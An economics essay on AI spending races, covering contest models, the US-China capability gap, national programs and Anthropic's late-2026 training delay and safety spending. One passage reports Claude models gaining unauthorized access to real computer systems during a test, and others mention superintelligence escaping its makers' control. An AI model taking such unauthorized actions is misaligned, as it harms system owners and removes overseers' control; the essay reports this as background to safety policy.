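
| What the firms do | Firm A's chance of winning | Firm A's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| All five spend $1.6 trillion | 20% | $400 billion |
| A alone halves its spending | 11% | $311 billion |
| All five halve their spending | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
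| The other four halve theirs, and A doesn't | 33% | $1.7 trillion |

Whatever the others do, A does better spending $1.6 trillion than spending half that. This is the logic behind Pichai's and Zuckerberg's statements. Fear of underinvesting can be rational for each company even if all of them would gain from spending less.

### How much money decides the winner

No developer spends anything like $1.6 trillion. The basic model assumes that twice the money gives a firm twice the odds of its rival, which is a strong assumption. Economists relax it by adding a parameter r, so that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to x^r. If r is zero, money makes no difference. If r is 1, the basic model applies. Each of n equal rivals then spends

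x = rV(n − 1)/n²

With five rivals, this formula holds only if r is at most 1.25. Above that, every rival would expect to lose money by spending that much, and some would drop out.

| r | Each of five rivals spends | All spend together | A firm's chance if it alone doubles its spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.6 trillion | $8 trillion | 33% |
| 0.5 | $800 billion | $4 trillion | 26% |
| 0.3 | $480 billion | $2.4 trillion | 24% |
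| 0.1 | $160 billion | $800 billion | 21% |
| 0.04 | $64 billion | $320 billion | 20.4% |

The frontier developers' share of capex in 2026 is very roughly $290 billion, or a little under $60 billion each. If the prize is worth $10 trillion, that spending fits an r of just under 0.04, at which doubling a budget hardly changes a developer's chance of winning.

But that comparison is unfair because it sets one year of spending against a prize that takes several years to win. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 ($452 billion) and OpenAI's plan for the same period ($856 billion) correspond to r values of about 0.3 and 0.5. If money matters that much, developers' long-term plans are roughly what the model predicts for a $10 trillion prize, and the apparent shortfall mostly disappears, though developers could still cut those plans.

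We also cannot tell from budgets whether developers think the prize is small or think money has little effect, because spending in the formula depends on r and V only through their product. A developer spends $60 billion if it expects a $10 trillion prize and r is just under 0.04, or if it expects a $375 billion prize and r is 1. A critic who argues from the size of the stakes that developers spend too little therefore needs separate evidence that money helps to win.

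Anthropic's success in 2026 with less compute than OpenAI suggests that r is low over a single year. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot, suggests the same. It scored 46 on the new Intelligence Index, two points more than Muse Wonder, though Muse Wonder Full may have done better.

But r could be larger over a longer period or at a later stage. Every company near the top has access to an enormous amount of compute, so a large budget may be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. And if AI begins to do most AI research, a small advantage in compute might grow into a decisive one. In that case, developers should want the most compute just before AI takes over the research.

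### Lessons from patent races

The contest model assumes that the prize exists regardless of who wins it or when. In the patent-race models that economists developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, spending also brings the discovery forward, which benefits society.

Glenn Loury published one of the main models in 1979. A firm spends x on research, which gives it a certain chance h of making the discovery each year. Its rivals have a combined yearly chance a, and the firm discounts future money at a rate ρ. Its expected profit is

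V·h/(ρ + h + a) − x

Loury found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, but that the discovery tends to come sooner. He also found that firms in such a race spend more than is best for society. A firm that improves its chances gains partly because the discovery comes sooner and partly because it may take the prize from a rival. Society benefits only from the earlier date. If the prize is worth as much to society as to the winner, another small increase in h is worth

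(ρ + a)/ρ

times as much to the firm as to society. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and each of five firms has a 10% chance of success each year. The four rivals' combined chance is 40%, so the ratio is 5. A firm would willingly pay $5 for a gain in speed that was worth $1 to society.

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz reached a related conclusion in 1980, in a model where firms do research to lower their production costs. Each firm can spend too little on research while the industry spends too much in total, because several firms pay separately to learn the same things. Production costs are then higher than they should be, despite the extra research spending. AI developers may be in a similar position. Several pay for their own huge pretraining runs on similar text, and a single run with all their compute might produce a better model at a lower total cost. But if only one developer trained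 models, customers would lose the benefit of price competition, and nobody else would be trying a different approach if that developer made a mistake.

Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Stiglitz and Jean Tirole asked in 1983 when a firm that is behind should give up. If progress is steady and everyone can see who is ahead, even a small lead can end the race. The laggard knows that the leader will match anything it does, so it stops spending, and the leader can then slow down too. The laggard keeps going if it has a chance to leapfrog the leader, for example through a lucky discovery or by speeding up before the leader notices.

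Meta's decision to rebuild its lab makes sense only if a lagging firm can overtake the leaders, or if second or third place is worth having. Recent rankings suggest that firms can catch up quickly. On October 27, Google's best model was sixth on the Intelligence Index with 50 points. Three weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, ahead of the model that had led in October. Such changes encourage laggards to continue and keep leaders from relaxing. They also suggest that a lead may not last long, which would make it less valuable.

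Leaks of knowledge between firms have the opposite effect on spending. Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and Zuckerberg personally recruited for his new lab from across the field. Some developers also give away their work. Fried notes that Meta recently let anyone download its model Muse Glimmer, though not Muse Wonder.

Suppose every dollar a developer spends helps each rival as much as b dollars of the rival's own spending. In the basic contest with r equal to 1, each developer then spends

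x = V(n − 1)(1 − b) / (n²[1 + b(n − 1)])

With five developers and a $10 trillion prize, each spends $1.6 trillion if nothing leaks, $267 billion if leakage (b) is 0.5, and $76 billion if it is 0.8. Spending falls because a developer has little reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals will soon share. Heavy leakage could therefore explain today's budgets even if the prize is large and r is not low.

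Whether the industry then spends too little for society depends on how much of the value goes to people outside it. In Loury's model, if the winner keeps a fraction k of the total benefit, a small increase in h is worth k(ρ + a)/ρ times as much to the firm as to society. With the figures above, the effects of racing and of benefits going to outsiders cancel out when the winner keeps 20%. One estimate of the share that would reconcile GATE's result with actual spending is 4%. At that share, the firm values extra speed only a fifth as much as society does, so the industry would spend too little even though its members were racing, at least before counting any harm from haste.

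### How well the assumptions fit Meta and Google

The model assumes a single prize, but Google leads in user votes, OpenAI and Anthropic in the hardest tests, and Meta in cheap models, so several firms may share the market. Sharing alone doesn't change the model's prediction. A firm that cares only about its expected profit will spend as much for a 20% chance of $10 trillion as for a certain $2 trillion, provided the chance and the amount depend in the same way on its share of total spending. Sharing reduces spending only if a firm can get part of the prize without competing for it. If the developers would divide $7 trillion of the $10 trillion whatever they spent, they would compete only for the other $3 trillion, and each would spend $480 billion.

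Google and Meta could also lose existing business, since AI assistants might replace some Google searches and people might spend less time on Meta's apps. In August 2026, Zuckerberg called concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He therefore seems to think that someone else controlling AI would harm more than Meta's profits.

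Fear of falling behind can justify spending that no firm expects to earn back. If every firm except the winner also loses L from its existing business, the stakes rise from V to V + L. With V at $10 trillion and L at $2 trillion, each of five firms spends $1.92 trillion and on average ends up $1.52 trillion worse off. All five would be better off without the race, but a firm that spent nothing would be sure to lose $2 trillion, so each still prefers to compete.

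Google designs its own chips, has a large cloud business and can offer its models to billions of people, so winning may be worth more to Google than to a start-up. Rivals compete less fiercely when the prize is worth more to one than to the other. In a contest between two firms that both value the prize at $10 trillion, each spends $2.5 trillion. If one of them values it at only $2.5 trillion, that firm spends $400 billion and the other spends $1.6 trillion. Total spending falls from $5 trillion to $2 trillion because the weaker firm has less to gain and the stronger one can stay ahead while spending less.

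When a shortage of money or chips keeps companies from spending as much as they want, their budgets are little evidence of what control of the most advanced AI is worth. Spending $1.6 trillion would take all of Alphabet's revenue for about three years, or Meta's for about six. By late 2026, both companies were spending more cash than they took in, so money had begun to constrain them, although both could still sell shares or bonds.

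Money was less of a constraint when Zuckerberg gave his interview. Meta had $10.6 billion of free cash flow that quarter and spent $19.4 billion on capex, so it could have spent over half as much again without raising any money. Either he feared overspending more than he admitted, or Meta could not get more chips, buildings and power quickly. Capex rose by 80% over the following year, which suggests that construction and supply delays were an important part of why Meta didn't spend more at the time.

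The assumption that losers never get their spending back fits Google and Meta worst. A company that loses the race can still rent out the data centers it built or use them for something else. Google Cloud's profits show that renting can pay well.

Firms spend more when they can recover some of the money. If they eventually recover half of what they spend, whoever wins, each dollar costs them 50 cents. Each of the five rivals then spends $3.2 trillion, twice as much as before, and together they still lose $8 trillion after recovering the other half. Pichai's argument that Google can reuse its equipment is therefore a good reason for Google to spend heavily, but it doesn't make the race cheaper for the industry.

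The argument also has limits. Most of Alphabet's technical investment goes on equipment that lasts only around six years, so Google has to find another use for it quickly. Developers cannot recover chip time used in a failed training run. Demand for rented capacity also depends partly on the race. Anthropic alone has promised Google at least $121.3 billion. Google Cloud's total backlog of signed orders was a little over $500 billion in July, according to 东方财富网. If developers stopped trying to outspend each other, many data centers would come onto the rental market just as their best customers needed less capacity.

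Meta has fewer other uses for its equipment than Google because it has no comparable cloud business. It can use spare chips to improve its feeds and advertising, which brought in most of its revenue, but it needs only a limited number for that. If its AI spending fails to pay off, Meta would therefore lose more per dollar spent than Google would. Meta's capex is still a larger share of its revenue than Google's, perhaps because Meta started behind and had to build faster to catch up.

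### Too little for one firm and too much for all

In the contest model, the same budget can be both too small and too large. Suppose five developers compete for a $10 trillion prize, r is 0.3, and each spends $100 billion. If one of them doubles its spending, its chance of winning rises from 20% to about 23.5%. The extra chance is worth about $350 billion and costs $100 billion, so the developer was spending too little to serve its own interests. Its best response to the others' budgets would be to spend about $630 billion.

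If all five double their spending, they spend another $500 billion in total, and each still has a 20% chance. Only their suppliers gain, unless the extra money also makes AI better or brings it sooner. Evidence that Meta or Anthropic would profit from buying more compute is therefore not evidence that the industry should buy more.

Pichai said only that underinvesting was the greater risk "for us", meaning Google, and his reasons apply to a company with many uses for spare equipment. His statement does little to justify heavy borrowing by a smaller developer, and even less to justify government subsidies for the whole industry.

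## The United States and China: how much time a spending lead buys

American AI developers spend far more than Chinese ones, so comparing the two countries' models shows roughly how much time a large spending advantage buys. On broad tests in 2026, leading Chinese models were two to eight months behind the best American ones.

### The gap in spending

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI took the figures from the start-ups' share prospectuses and from press reports about Anthropic, and they cover different periods.

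| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | Full year | First nine months | First six months |
| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Total, at a yearly rate | $6.8 billion | $240 million | $384 million |

At yearly rates, the ratio is about 11 to 1.

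The spending gap between the countries is smaller, because China's largest technology companies spend much more than its start-ups. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects Chinese capital spending on AI to double to $139 billion in 2026, about 17% of the roughly $800 billion it estimates for the United States, and to reach $193 billion in 2027. The gap in data center capacity is smaller still. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026 and more than 24 in China. Those figures include data centers that do no AI work, and a gigawatt of capacity in China often runs less powerful chips.

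A shortage of money limits Chinese developers, as do American export controls. Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI financing gap* that DeepSeek's founder says the company "simply can't afford to train the largest models". In 2025, private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI and $285.9 billion into American AI. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them.

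China could narrow the gap with the leading American developers by pooling its compute in a single project. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected China to hold about 12% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 and the largest American developers to hold 15% to 20% each. If those shares are right, a project with all of China's compute would have 60% to 80% as much as one leading American company.

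### The gap in capability

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on an index of many tests. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing better in the meantime.

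Other estimates are mostly longer. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, published two of them.

| Source | Chinese or open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, June 2026 release | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

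The choice of test explains much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 81%. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%.

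Kimi's results also vary. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in October, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). On the revised index, which uses mostly private data, it was well behind the leader. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that its predecessor, Kimi K3, was far behind at hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

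None of these figures measures the national gap exactly. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and some open models are American. More importantly, the tests mostly cover released models, and American developers may have had stronger ones in private for months. A lag of three to six months is a fair summary of late 2026 for someone choosing an AI service. But a government worried about what a rival's laboratory can do also has to consider unreleased models, and the gap could be quite different with those included.

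### How followers catch up

If only compute mattered, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind, because that is how long the leader's compute takes to grow tenfold if it quadruples every year. If the rival also had equally good methods, and these doubled the value of everyone's compute each year, the lag would be about 13 months. To be only three to eight months behind, the rival has to get 2.5 to 6 times as much out of each chip as the leader does.

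Epoch AI considers three ways to do this. One is to invent better methods than the leader. DeepSeek has produced several that others adopted, and a company with few chips has more reason to look for ways to use less compute. But testing ideas also takes compute, and richer companies can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch therefore doubts that poorer developers innovate faster.

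A follower can also copy the leader's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several rivals produced their own within months. Just knowing that something works saves a follower from trying many things that don't. But the follower still has to work out the details and then run its own training, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their 2025 compute budgets on research and training, so copying hadn't freed them from the cost of experiments.

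The third way, loosely called distillation, is for the follower to ask the leader's model many questions and train its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to a smaller model.

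| Model | Parameters in use per token | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

The medium student model kept nearly all of its teacher's ability in mathematics but lost much of its ability in science. A distilled model can therefore look closer to the frontier than it is, especially on popular tests. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold, which fits the 2.5- to 6-fold gain that the lag implies.

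Followers also pay less because they buy later. If a dollar buys 27.5% more computing each year, the initial rate in GATE, and better methods double what that computing achieves each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $390 million a year from now. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capabilities index less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

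### What a temporary lead is worth

Suppose a developer that is ahead of everyone earns an extra $100 billion a year, and its rivals catch up after six months. The lead is worth $50 billion, so the developer should spend at most $50 billion extra to get it. More generally, the most it should spend is

π × T × Δp

where π is the extra yearly profit, T is the length of the lead in years, and Δp is how much the spending raises the chance of getting it.

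| What the extra spending does | Most it can be worth |
|---|---|
| Secures a six-month lead that the developer otherwise wouldn't have | $50 billion |
| Raises the chance of a six-month lead from 25% to 75% | $25 billion |
| Lengthens a certain lead from four months to six | $17 billion |
| Raises the chance of a three-month lead from 25% to 75% | $12.5 billion |

Even $100 billion a year is generous, since it exceeds any frontier developer's annualized revenue in the fall of 2026. Nearby rivals also limit what a leader can charge. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model cost 60% as much as the best closed one and scored three points lower on the Intelligence Index.

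A lead can be worth more if customers stay after it ends. An extra $5 billion a year from them indefinitely is worth another $50 billion at a 10% discount rate, which doubles the value of the lead. A developer that renews its lead with every new model earns the whole $100 billion each year and could spend up to that much a year to stay ahead.

For Anthropic, however, a lead over Moonshot is of limited value while OpenAI and Google are close behind, because its profits depend on its lead over its nearest rival in any country. Only the American government has a reason to value a lead over China that several American companies share.

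### Could AI research make a lead last?

A lead could be worth more if a leading model can speed up the research that produces its successor, because the leader might then pull further ahead before followers had a comparable model. A lead worth $100 billion a year would be worth $1 trillion if it lasted forever, at a 10% discount rate, which is 20 times as much as if it lasted six months. Even a 5% chance that a six-month lead would become permanent would roughly double its value.

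A simple model shows when this would happen. Let g be the gap between leader and follower, measured in months of progress at today's pace. Each month, the leader gains d from having more compute, and the follower closes a fraction c of the gap by copying. If every month of progress in hand makes the leader's research faster by a, then

monthly change in g = d + ag − cg

The gap settles at d/(c − a) if a is smaller than c, and grows without limit otherwise. The next table uses made-up values of d = 0.5 and c = 0.1, so each month the leader's extra compute gains it half a month of progress and the follower closes a tenth of the gap.

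| Research speed gained per month of progress (a) | The gap settles at |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 months |
| 0.025 | 6.7 months |
| 0.05 | 10 months |
| 0.075 | 20 months |
| 0.1 or more | It never settles |

A lasting lead therefore requires the leader's research to speed up by more than copying lets followers recover, but AI doesn't have to make research ten or a hundred times faster. The leader can also slow copying by keeping its best models to itself, though it would lose sales.

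If AI speeds up research, a lead can grow in capability without growing in time. Suppose AI makes research five times as fast, and a follower gets the same AI six months after the leader. By then, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The follower can then repeat the same steps at the same speed and stay six months behind. Its models would be much further below the leader's than a six-month lag means today, but it would still reach the same level later unless the leader used that advantage, commercially or politically, to stop it.

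Extra spending could buy such a lead only if AI sped up all of research, including choosing and running experiments, and not just programming. Progress would also have to continue without quickly becoming harder, and the leader would have to protect its methods and model weights from theft. Finally, compute would have to help determine who gets there first. Dean's forecast suggests why it might. In it, the leading company at the end of 2027 runs about a million copies of superhuman AI researchers on 6% of its compute and uses 35% for their experiments. A rival with a tenth as many chips could run fewer researchers and, more importantly, test fewer of their ideas.

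Some evidence suggests that the gap is widening. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between the United States and China may be growing. The analysis of 17 tests found that open models were closest to the frontier in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI's pretraining has also improved much faster since early 2026, though the company may only be catching up. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that AI's help with research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" but would probably matter more within a few years.

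Most public comparisons, however, suggest that the gap is narrowing. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. SemiAnalysis compared older models and found that DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Mozilla found that the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within a year, but that is unlikely because copying gets harder as there is less left to copy.

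There is no good public evidence yet that a lead in AI compounds. Evidence from released models would arrive late, however, because a developer whose AI had sharply accelerated its research would have good reasons to keep that AI private. An investor could reasonably put the chance of a lasting lead at 5% or 20%. A six-month lead would be worth about $50 billion at 5% and about $240 billion at 20%.

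Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes a less dramatic way for a lead to last. Closed developers may be able to train continuously on feedback from their users, which a company that gives its models away can't easily collect. The post attributes the long-run gap more to economics than to ability. A tenfold advantage in revenue pays for more compute, which may bring in still more revenue, even if AI never does research by itself.

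### Governments as backers

A government can value a lead in AI for benefits that no shareholder would pay for, such as military strength. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI as capable as people at every mental task. It wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts, and the Defense Department to give the project's orders the highest priority with suppliers.

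No such program followed in the next year. The closest thing was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. In the order, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a shared AI platform for research. The mission is meant to speed up scientific discovery, not to build human-level AI first.

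Companies have spent more on AI than the US government spent on either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, put both at about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years.

| Program | Share of US GDP in one year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, at its peak | 0.4% |
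| Apollo, at its peak | 0.4% |
| Capex of five American technology companies, 2026 | 2.4% |
| Rough share of that capex for frontier developers | 0.9% |

A program of 0.4% of GDP would cost about $125 billion a year today, only slightly more than Anthropic alone has committed to spend in an average year from late 2027 through 2030. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' effort, because much of their capital spending pays for ordinary cloud services that they expect to sell at a profit, whereas the government got no revenue from the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. Even so, a new Manhattan Project would not cost much more than the private sector already spends.

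Federal orders might not add much compute either. While chips and memory are scarce, such orders would mostly raise prices or take chips from other buyers. Priority rules would also take chips from other buyers, but without raising prices. The government could add more compute by paying for factories and power lines that companies consider too risky.

Restricting a rival's supply is much cheaper. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. ChinaTechNews.com's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next model and that Moonshot's major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months. If each new Moonshot model is two months behind the frontier at release and the frontier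 advances steadily, Moonshot's lag averages five months with a six-month release cycle and eight months with a one-year cycle.

Those extra three months would cost American taxpayers almost nothing, though Nvidia would lose sales. The gain may be temporary, because Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia equipment to Chinese suppliers, whose chips could improve faster with the extra money.

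China doesn't appear to have a Manhattan Project for AI that the United States would need to match. Rhodium Group expects state-led investment to keep going mainly to chips, not to the companies that train frontier models. That could change, and Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of growing interest in human-level AI.

The original Manhattan Project also shows how long a very large lead can last. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own in August 1949. That four-year lead was much longer than any lead in AI so far, but the United States did not turn it into permanent control.

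### Why a bid for dominance could backfire

Rival states can sabotage a leader's AI as well as copy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that a state would try to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. They describe a standoff, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back because it expects others to sabotage any attempt at dominance. Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to attacks on power plants or data centers. A national project in a remote compound would be easy to see and therefore an obvious target.

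In such a world, more spending can make a country less safe. Suppose it raises the chance of a decisive lead by 10 percentage points and the chance of a major war by 2 points. Even ignoring its cost, the spending is then worthwhile only if the war would do less than five times as much harm as the lead would do good.

The threat of sabotage might not work as the paper describes. A state would have to notice that a rival was close, and progress from better methods on existing chips is hard to see from outside. Developers can also spread training over many sites, and an attack might delay a project by only months while risking retaliation. The private buildout's share of GDP is already several times Apollo's, and China's visible response has been to buy and make more chips. Covert sabotage would not be visible, though, and Chinese leaders may see companies selling AI services as less threatening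 than a government project whose stated aim is to win.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to make more AI chips at home, since it depends on Taiwan for them, and to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. They don't conclude that the country should spend little. A chip factory makes a country less vulnerable without threatening others the way a rush to superintelligence would.

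Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rational rival has strong reasons to attack before the system is finished. A system that powerful might also escape its makers' control, and if it didn't, the few people in charge of it could threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives example scores for one country, where higher is better.

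| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other country does, but in the trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to race. A public American program to reach superintelligence first could push China's estimate above 50% and start a race. Inspections or other ways of checking on large training runs could lower both countries' estimates.

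Which table is right depends on how dangerous winning would be. Someone who thinks that developers can control superintelligence and that China would not attack will see a prisoner's dilemma and want the government to spend more. Katzke and Futerman's argument is also weaker if AI remains a profitable technology in which leads last a few months, because nobody would start a war over such a lead. But then the strategic case for a national project is weak too, and a lead is worth roughly what companies can earn from it before rivals catch up.

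## Anthropic's training delay: is the shortfall in safety?

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had the top-ranked public model, plenty of cash and contracts for far more compute, but Amodei said its security and alignment (methods for making a model behave as people intend) were not good enough. This suggests that Anthropic had spent too little on safety, whether or not it had spent enough on chips.

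### What Anthropic held back

Amodei made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to improve AI more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

The training delay gives Anthropic time to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

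Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect requests for help with things like cyberattacks. Johnson reports that the company also limited its employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to research more capable models, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to keep AI from building its own successors faster than people can check them.

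Events over the summer had given Anthropic good reasons for caution. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a setup error in a test exposed them to the internet. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It then paused some training, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

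### Why six weeks may amount to three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas, improve existing models and prepare a better training run during the delay.

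The group expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up, because the wait recurs with each new model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, while Anthropic's trial covers only models that advance the frontier.

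Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead is worth $100 billion a year, as in the earlier example, losing six weeks of it costs about $12 billion. Anthropic loses much less if its other research recovers most of the lost time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent those weeks refining the result anyway, but outsiders can't check this.

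Investors did not seem worried. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But rumors had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as probably overblown, Nolan reports. The rise may still reflect excitement about the rumors more than approval of the delay.

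### How much developers spend on safety

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research took about 12%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed publishing such figures regularly and warned that they would change if developers agreed to slow down.

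Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If 60% to 80% of that went to research, a 6% share for safety comes to $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion a year. This rough figure is based on a single week and on Anthropic's own definition of safety work. It leaves out salaries and probably the compute that screens customers' requests.

Anthropic is putting more people on safety. Nolan reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. At the $5 million salary assumed earlier for top researchers, 100 people cost $500 million a year. Anthropic also gives up the work these people would have done to make its models more capable.

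Another measure is the share of developers' published research that is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates this by having a language model classify each publication by its title. This method probably overstates the share of effort that goes to safety, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret. It also counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project.

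None of these figures measures how much developers spend on security. A developer has strong reasons to pay for it, because a thief who copies the weights can quickly erase its lead. If a six-month lead is worth $50 billion, reducing the chance of theft by five percentage points is worth $2.5 billion to the developer. Anthropic nevertheless decided that its security was not good enough for its next model, so it may have spent less than even its own profit justified. Another explanation is that better security takes time to build, however much a company spends.

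Developers have less reason to prevent disasters that mostly harm other people. US agencies that write safety rules value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more. By that measure, cutting the chance that everyone in the United States dies by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $3.4 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion that considers only the loss of its own value gains $1 billion from the same reduction.

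### What people would pay to survive

In his 2025 paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones estimated how much society should spend. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that large.

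If a life is valued at $10 million, people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. But these figures assume the money would remove the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do.

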